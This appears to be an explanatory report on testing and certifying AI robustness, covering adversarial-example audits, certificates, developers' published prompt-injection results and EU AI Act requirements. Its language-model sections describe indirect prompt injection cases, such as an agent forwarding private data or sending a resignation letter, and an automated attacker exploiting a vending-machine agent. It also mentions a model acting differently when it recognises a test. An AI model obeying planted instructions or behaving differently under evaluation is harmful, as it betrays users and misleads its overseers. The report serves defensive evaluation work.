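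1. Auditors take a model trained on the original data and estimate how close each training image is to a boundary between classes. They calculate the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its score for the runner-up, and subtract an estimate of how far a permitted alteration could reduce that gap.
2. They select the 1% of images with the lowest results and change each label to the runner-up class, leaving the image itself unaltered.
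3. They adversarially train a new model on the changed data and check which of the wrong labels it has learned.
4. For each of those canaries, they use PGD to search for a small change that makes the model return to the original, correct label.

On CIFAR10, with a limit of 8 levels, a network given standard adversarial training learned 67.4% of the 500 wrong labels, and the search reversed 91.1% of those. Changes of up to 4 levels reversed 61.1%. Jung and Szyller also tested TRADES and MART. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples.

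| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate, ordinary images | Canaries reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three methods differ little on the ordinary measures but by almost 27 points in their canary results. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests can miss systematic weaknesses.

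However, the 91.1% is not comparable with an ordinary attack success rate, because this search turns a wrong answer back into the correct one, which may well be easier than turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Jung and Szyller's control experiment supports this caution. They picked 500 ordinary training images that were about as close to a boundary as the canaries and left their labels unchanged. The network still assigned 23.8% of these to the runner-up class, and the search returned 99.2% of those to the correct class, with even smaller changes on average. Images near a boundary were therefore already fragile, and the wrong labels mainly made the fragility show up more often. The audit seems more useful for comparing training methods than for estimating how many plates a smuggler could disguise.

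The audit also requires far more access than an attack test. Auditors must have the training data, the training procedure and the new model's weights, and must be able to train a model from scratch. An outside assessor who can only send images to the tunnel classifier could not run the audit. For the small CIFAR10 network, the extra training run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, and selecting and testing the canaries took about a minute. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks learned only 2% to 15% of the wrong labels, so auditors have fewer usable canaries.

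The audited model also differs from the deployed one. A tunnel classifier that was deliberately taught wrong labels should not be installed, so the audit result describes the training method rather than the exact weights in use at the barrier.

### Certificates and randomised smoothing

Attacks can only show that a model fails. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated limit changes the model's output for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a guarantee. For the same model, images and limit,

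$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small alteration to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one and the most common answer can't change abruptly.

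Suppose the network gives the winning class for a share *p* of noisy copies, and the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation σ. In the simplified case that treats all other classes as a single rival with probability 1 − *p*, the answer cannot change as long as the total length of the alteration (the L2 measure) is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The formula comes from the worst possible network, where an alteration of length *d* reduces the winning share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$. That share stays above one half until *d* reaches *R*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius *R* is 1.16.

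Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 levels to one value, 25 levels to 100 values, or 8 levels to 1,000 values. The tunnel's threat model allows 8 levels on all 150,000 values, a total length of about 12. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of less than one level per value when the change is spread evenly over the whole plate image.

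Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and used a lower limit with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 copies are classified the same way, using that limit reduces the radius from 1.16 to about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 are, the radius is limited to about 1.9, for the same reason as in trials without failures. If the lower limit on *p* is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate.

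In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and, using a second classifier with more noise, 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, and the classifiers' accuracy without an attack was 67% and 44% respectively. Jung and Szyller audited smoothing certificates on CIFAR10 and found no violations, but canaries had an average radius of 0.06, compared with 0.45 for ordinary images.

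Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019, far too long for a lorry waiting at a barrier. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the full procedure with a faster check, calibrated on a separate set of images. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, their check approved 56% of images using 51 runs of the network per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 2,000. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits wrong approvals only to an average of 5% over many inputs, and those errors could all fall on one class of plate.

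*LipNeXt* (2026) instead uses a mathematical limit on how fast a network's output can change, and extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. The resulting certificates do not depend on random sampling. *LipNeXt* argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses even when fewer than 0.1% of its certificates are wrong. For the tunnel, that error would be small compared with the threats the certificate does not cover.

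### What verification tools can prove in 2026

Formal verification produces a proof about the network itself, without adding noise. A verifier starts with the permitted range of every pixel value and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each internal value. Suppose it finds that the correct class scores between 5 and 9 and its closest rival between 3 and 6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the correct class always scores higher. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If the scores are 5–7 against 3–4.5 in one case and 7–9 against 4–6 in the other, the correct class scores higher in both and the proof is complete. With enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no permitted alteration changes the classification or finds one that does.

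*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of verification tools. The table shows results for small image networks trained to be easy to verify. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Test images and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
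|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2 levels | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR10, 2 levels | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR10, 8 levels | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These results give both a lower and an upper bound on the true figure, whereas attack tests cannot give a lower bound. For the wider network, robust accuracy at 2 levels is at least 60.3% and at most 74.6%, which is the total if every undecided image is robust.

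Getting a proof means accepting lower accuracy. The leading model on RobustBench gets 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR10 images right and 73.7% under attack at 8 levels, compared with 57.2% and a certified 35.5% for the network with a proof. The leading model's developers cannot prove the 73.7% figure, but its true robustness may still be much higher than the certified network's.

The competition also included networks that recognise German traffic signs, and these are the most similar to the tunnel classifier. They have at most 1.8 million parameters and read images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and were checked for changes of at most 1 level. One benchmark used VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, and allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image, though the tools may not have solved every task. For language, the tools checked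 small classifiers that sort sentences after another model has converted them into 30 numbers, which is a much simpler task than verifying a chatbot.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once while solving 3,164 tasks, but the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) explains that rounding can produce false certificates, where the deployed network changes its answer within the limit certified as safe. Testers should therefore record the verifier's version and the arithmetic it assumed, and also run attacks on certified images.

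### What certificates leave out

A certificate covers only the alterations in its mathematical description. The earlier sticker, which covers 2% of the image, makes a change with a total length of about 32, well outside the example radius of 1.16. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to other limits and to geometric changes such as rotation, but that it was designed for classification. Fog, mud and free text are much harder to describe as a set of permitted alterations.

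A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on labelled test images, but it is still a proportion of a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. Attackers may also be able to exploit the procedure because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, someone can alter an image so that a smoothed classifier often declines to answer. At the tunnel, every such refusal would send a lorry to the attendant, and enough refusals could block the entrance.

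The ISO/IEC 24029 standards include formal methods for assessing robustness, but the tunnel developers have no practical way to prove their 49% figure. Their network is much larger than the ones in the table, they did not train it to be easy to verify, and the smoothing radius in the example is far smaller than their 8-level limit. They can justify saying that robust accuracy is probably no higher than 52%, but they have no proven minimum above zero.

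## What do developers of deployed language models test and publish?

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will respond to every attack, so developers rely on attack tests. Several say they trained their models against attacks, and they publish some of their test results in reports, blog posts and system cards, which are documents that accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards. Most of the published results concern prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. Attack success rates have dropped a lot from one model generation to the next, but these results rarely show how much adversarial training contributed. Readers also cannot use the figures to rank different companies' models.

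### Prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for a user. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise the latest emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The model receives the request and the emails together as text, and it cannot perfectly separate instructions it should follow from material it should only read. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override instructions that should take priority.

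Jailbreak tests don't cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a model that never produces harmful content could follow such instructions. They might call for forwarding an email, for example, which is an ordinary task when the user asks for it.

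### Gemini before and after adversarial training

Shi and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Each test conversation contained private information, such as a passport number. The attacker could write an email or a calendar entry but could not see the conversation, and the attack succeeded only if the model passed on the exact information. An automated search developed attack texts on one set of conversations, and the team then measured how often the best text worked in other conversations. A 90% success rate therefore means that the same text worked in 90% of those other conversations.

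The team trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a response that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the robustness carries over to a tool that wasn't attacked in the training data.

| Automated attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
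|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The six attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. But an attacker would choose the method that works best, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar.

The comparison also mixes two changes, because Gemini 2.5 was both more capable and adversarially trained. Shi and colleagues suspect that the added capability helped TAP and Actor-Critic, which generate attacks in ordinary language. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow planted ones. The effect of adversarial training alone could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

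Before running these attacks, the team tried 1,799 prompts containing attack texts developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The team acknowledges that it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had run only this test.

Adaptive attacks are sometimes weaker than non-adaptive ones. When the team tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each, the adaptive version did worse than the non-adaptive version in 8 of the 24 cases. Something like gradient masking may explain those cases, so testers need both kinds of attack.

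Shi and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not always make a model worse at ordinary tasks, noting that Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. This result is reasonable evidence of general quality, but it does not show whether the model now ignores emailed instructions that the user wants it to follow.

### Attackers trained with reinforcement learning

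*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The model learned from its own successes and failures, and it could test an attack in simulation and improve it before submitting it. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing. In one published example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation letter to the chief executive instead.

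OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacker, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rates, so readers cannot tell how often attacks still succeed.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and completing their original tasks. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

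TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol in OpenAI's August 2026 update, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two other versions.

OpenAI measured the 0.05% with the attacker used in training, as the tunnel developers did for their original 61%. The test environments were new, but OpenAI does not report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, the kind of test that revealed weaknesses in the hardened Go programs.

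Some attacks may also succeed more often than the 0.05% average. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack with success rates of up to 95% or more on GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports only that the rate is "below 10%", which could still be many times the average.

### Results with and without outer safeguards

A deployed model usually has other protections around it, such as a classifier that scans web pages for planted instructions or a rule that the user must confirm purchases. A model-only test leaves these out, while a full-system test includes them. At the tunnel, a model-only test would cover only the tunnel's classifier, while a full-system test would also include the attendant who checks cargo papers.

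In November 2025, Anthropic published both kinds of result for its Claude browser extension. It had trained Claude on simulated web content containing prompt injections, rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. In the test, an automated attacker combined known techniques, adapted its attacks to the model, and had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | Model only | With the old safeguards | With the new safeguards |
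|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. The last column hardly shows that Opus 4.5 was considerably harder to attack than the others. This difference matters to a company that builds its own agent on one of these models, because the agent would lack the browser extension's safeguards unless the company added something similar.

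Each percentage comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, they cover only 22 to 32 environments, so the margin of error is probably wider than it would be for that many independent attempts.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind got an even larger effect by adding a single instruction after the untrusted text, warning the model not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate through the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The same warning had reduced it to 10.8% on the undefended Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this scenario seems to have come from the warning. But the warning could also interfere when a user wants the assistant to share private data with someone they trust.

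Full-system tests can also include a real product. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, and OpenAI then let it attack the real one. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

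### The published accounts side by side

The table compares the four accounts. "Not stated" marks a detail that the company's account leaves out.

| | Gemini 2.5 | ChatGPT Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 in Chrome | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of account | May 2025 | December 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker | Three automated searches | Trained attacking model | Automated attacker | GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used in training |
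| Attempts allowed | 2,160 queries to find TAP's best text | Not stated | 100 per environment | Not stated |
| Attacker adapted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, during each test |
| Outer safeguards | Off | Not stated | Off and on | Not stated |
| Success rate, earlier model | TAP: 99.8% (email), 100% (calendar) | Not stated | Sonnet 4.5: 13.8% off, 1.9% on | GPT-5.1: up to 95% or more for one class of direct attack |
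| Success rate, this model | TAP: 53.6% (email), 94.6% (calendar) | Not stated | 8.0% off, 1.4% on | Below 10% for that class, 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks overall |
| Same model without adversarial training | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row shows the most important gap. All the before-and-after figures compare models that also differ in size, data or other training, so readers of these four accounts cannot attribute the changes to adversarial training. The tunnel developers can attribute the rise in robust accuracy to adversarial training because they tested the classifier immediately before and after it.

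System cards now have a separate section on prompt injection. Examples include OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Recent attack success rates are low. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection in OpenAI's October 2026 results, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

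The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, that result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Anthropic still tells users of its Chrome extension that prompt injection is the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

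Even a single model can have very different success rates. VentureBeat took these results for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card:

| Setting | Attempts | Outer safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
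| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Both 0% and 78.6% are accurate figures, so an advertisement could cite the first and a critic the second. No simple formula can correct for the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would be enough to reach 79%. The actual rate was no higher after 200, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

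Developers also count successful attacks differently. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, gives browser attack success rates for Opus 4.6 of 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. The rate without safeguards is ten times the 8.0% for Opus 4.5, but the 8.0% is a share of thousands of individual attempts, while the 80.41% matches 119 out of 148 cases. If each case allowed 20 independent attempts and counted as a failure when any of them worked, a model with an 8.0% rate per attempt would score 81%. The two models might therefore be equally robust.

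The attacker's skill matters just as much. Human testers found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of one set of scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red came later, and OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, so both companies' findings may have been right at the time. A low success rate for one group of attackers is weak evidence that a stronger group would also have a low one.

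A company's own tests can change between cards too. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. That is higher than the 0% for Opus 4.6 four months earlier, but the later test may have been harder. The same June card gives 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is a much better comparison if both models faced the same attacks.

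Outside benchmarks can test different developers' models under the same conditions. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, The Decoder reports attack success rates after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains for a later version, so a gap of a few tenths of a point shouldn't count for much. A shared benchmark becomes less useful once developers train against it or models get nearly everything right. OpenAI says that its latest models already get nearly everything right on the commonly used robustness tests.

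### What developers withhold, and why

OpenAI says it does not show outsiders the Atlas agent's full reasoning because access to it helps OpenAI's own attacker find weaknesses before anyone else does. It also says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its products because a model trained to attack would be useful to criminals. The same risk is a reason to withhold working attack texts, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness, and perhaps for longer if the texts also work on other companies' models.

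These reasons are much weaker for the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards or the success rate. Publishing them carries some risk, since an attacker could learn from the Opus 4.6 figures that the model is easier to attack when it operates a computer than when it codes. But customers need this information to decide what to let the model do. Similarly, Anthropic says that publishing its browser results should help customers make informed decisions and encourage other companies to invest in defences.

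Secrecy is also a poor substitute for robustness. Shi and colleagues let their attacks adapt to each defence so that their evaluation would not depend on attackers being ignorant of it. A developer that keeps a defence secret should still test what happens if someone works out how it operates.

### What outside auditors can add

Developers can show auditors material that would be unsafe to publish. For example, in a biological safety evaluation, OpenAI gave the outside testing group SecureBio several versions of the same model with different safeguards switched on, according to the group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

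One part of the test used requests for help with evading biological screening. The model refused every request with the full production safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused when the outer classifiers were switched off, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, and the model would have had little protection of its own if the classifiers had failed.

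The same method would suit prompt injection. With confidential access, auditors could run the same attacks on the model alone and on the full system, check that the attacker had adapted, and examine the attacks that succeeded. They could also test a version saved before adversarial training, if the developer has one, which would fill the gap in the last row of the comparison table. The GPT-6 Astra card lists outside evaluations of alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but its robustness chapter has no separate section for outside tests.

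Auditors may also need records from real use, because a model can behave differently when it detects a test. In Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit did not measure prompt injection specifically, but an agent that resists planted instructions only when it treats the situation as a test would have a misleadingly low attack success rate in testing. Auditors could look for this by comparing test results with logged attacks on the deployed product.

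## What do the EU AI Act and the technical standards require?

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples. Providers must also set thresholds before they test, keep the test reports and tell their customers how robust the system is. Developers of large language models still decide much of what they publish about their attack tests, but the Act will give providers of high-risk systems less choice. It does not require adversarial training, set a minimum robust accuracy or name specific attacks. Technical standards could supply some of that detail, but most of the European ones are unfinished.

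The Act places its strictest requirements for permitted uses on high-risk AI systems. These include safety components in the management of road traffic, such as the tunnel classifier. The Act's requirements distinguish the provider, which places the system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the provider is the company that developed the classifier, and the deployer is the tunnel operator.

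### Appropriate robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces it in full. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans can provide some of this robustness.

Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, adversarial examples and several other kinds of attack.

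Machine-learning researchers would use "robustness" for resistance to both accidental errors and attacks, but the Act puts attacks under cybersecurity. If a classifier misreads a hazard plate because of a strip of tape, the error falls under paragraph 4 when the wind blew the tape there and under paragraph 5 when a smuggler stuck it on. The provider of the tunnel's classifier therefore needs both the fog tests and the attack tests.

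The words "where appropriate" qualify the list of measures but not the general duty to resist attacks. A provider might reasonably omit measures against adversarial examples if outsiders cannot influence the system's inputs. The tunnel's provider could hardly justify omitting them, because anyone with a lorry can alter its plate.

Adversarial training is one way to prevent such attacks. The provider could also have the control system compare each plate with the lorry's electronic cargo papers, or send doubtful cases to an attendant. Paragraph 5 does not rank these options.

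The Act also doesn't specify whether the classifier's 49% robust accuracy is enough. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The figure might be acceptable at the tunnel where an attendant checks every lorry's papers. It would be much harder to defend where the barrier opens on the classifier's output alone, especially since simulated stickers reduce accuracy to 14%.

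### Thresholds set before testing

Article 9 requires a risk management system that covers the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers must test the AI system before they sell it or put it into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, with the thresholds serving as acceptance criteria.

For the tunnel, the provider might decide in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for robust accuracy must be at least 45%. The full attack suite gave an interval of 46–52%, so the classifier would pass. If the provider had chosen 45% after seeing the result, the pass would be very weak evidence that the classifier is robust enough.

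A useful criterion also states which attacks the testers must run and requires them to look for stronger ones. Otherwise, a provider that sets the number early can still choose the attack later. Suppose the criterion is 55% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8 levels, with no attack specified. The classifier passes with 61% under the seven-step training attack but fails with 49% under the full suite.

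Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. At the tunnel, adversarial training reduces risk through design, and the attendant helps control the risk that remains. A warning in the manual about stickers would not excuse the provider from fixing a weakness that better design could feasibly remove.

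### Test reports and instructions for use

Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why they suit the system
- the main characteristics of the validation and test data
- the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
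- the cybersecurity measures
- decisions about trade-offs between the Act's requirements.

Because the requirement covers "all" test reports, a provider that ran both the training attack and the full suite cannot file only the report showing 61%. The duty to explain trade-offs covers the drop in clean accuracy from 97% to 93%, which the provider accepted in return for more robustness. However, Annex IV does not expressly require a comparison with the model before adversarial training, so an assessor might have to request it.

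The technical documentation is for authorities and assessors, while deployers get instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. Article 15 requires these instructions to state the system's accuracy. Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, and to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. The tunnel operator should therefore learn that thick fog lowers accuracy to 61% even without an attack.

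### General-purpose models with systemic risk

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it classes as having systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The article does not require adversarial training, so a provider could respond to a successful attack by retraining the model, adding a safeguard outside it or restricting access.

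Annex XI requires providers to describe their evaluation methods and results in detail. Where applicable, they must also describe their internal or external adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, such as alignment and fine-tuning. Adversarial training would normally count as an adaptation. Authorities can therefore learn more about it than the public does from system cards, although Annex XI does not explicitly require a comparison of the model before and after adversarial training, which system cards also lack.

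Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested one. The Commission instead points to a code of practice, which it presents as a comparable way to comply. However, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a provider has met the requirements.

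### The postponed deadlines

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Official Journal published it on 24 July and it entered into force three days later.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
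| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including the tunnel classifier | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers only part of the Act. Most of the other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and enforcement of the rules that applied earlier began the same day.

One reason for the postponement was that the standards were late. As European Parliament Research explains, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed that deadline as well.

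### The state of the European standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers do not have to follow it, but those who do are presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate areas on that list.

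In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including forming a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A year later, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

The robustness standard is especially far behind. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), said the draft prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", would be the basis for assessing both properties. But by July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed that number as a draft on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also gives the new title.

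The catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, Germany's standards body, confusingly combines the old title with a description of the transparency draft. According to DIN, robustness has moved to a new Part 5, and work on both that part and a new Part 4 on accuracy began on 4 August 2026. Providers of Annex III systems may therefore have little time between the publication of a robustness standard and the start of their duties.

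| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | prEN 18282 | Draft sent for comment in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
| Accuracy | Planned EN 18229-4 | Work began in August 2026 |
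| Robustness | Planned EN 18229-5 | Work began in August 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the subject of Article 9. The cybersecurity draft is the most relevant to attacks on the tunnel classifier.

### Draft prEN 18282 on cybersecurity

The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to help providers comply with Article 15(5). It went to national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Germany's public comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The text may still change. Even after publication, providers that follow the standard would be presumed to comply only if it is cited in the Official Journal.

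The contents list includes four clauses that bear directly on adversarial training and testing.

| Clause | Subject | Subheadings |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | Adversarial attacks or model evasion | General; prevent; detect; respond; resolve; control |
| 11.5 | Adversarial testing | General requirements; relevant attacks; test design and execution; assumptions about the attacker's knowledge |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | None |
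| 12.6 | Documentation of technical measures and testing | None |

These headings fit the needs of the tunnel's testers well. They cover the attacker's knowledge, and the separate clauses on measures and tests suggest that reporting the use of adversarial training would not be enough. But the free sample ends partway through the definitions, so the public can't read the clauses' requirements without buying the full draft, which costs at least €149.80 in Germany.

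Clause 11.9 begins on the same page as four other headings. This is weak evidence, but the clause probably has little room for numerical thresholds for different kinds of AI system, so providers may still have to choose and justify their own.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example could also cause trouble, because it refers to an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A sticker can change the pixels it covers by 150 levels, so a provider might argue that the perturbation is not small. The definition of model evasion has no size limit and includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Clause 10.3 names both adversarial examples and model evasion, so the sticker should be within its scope.

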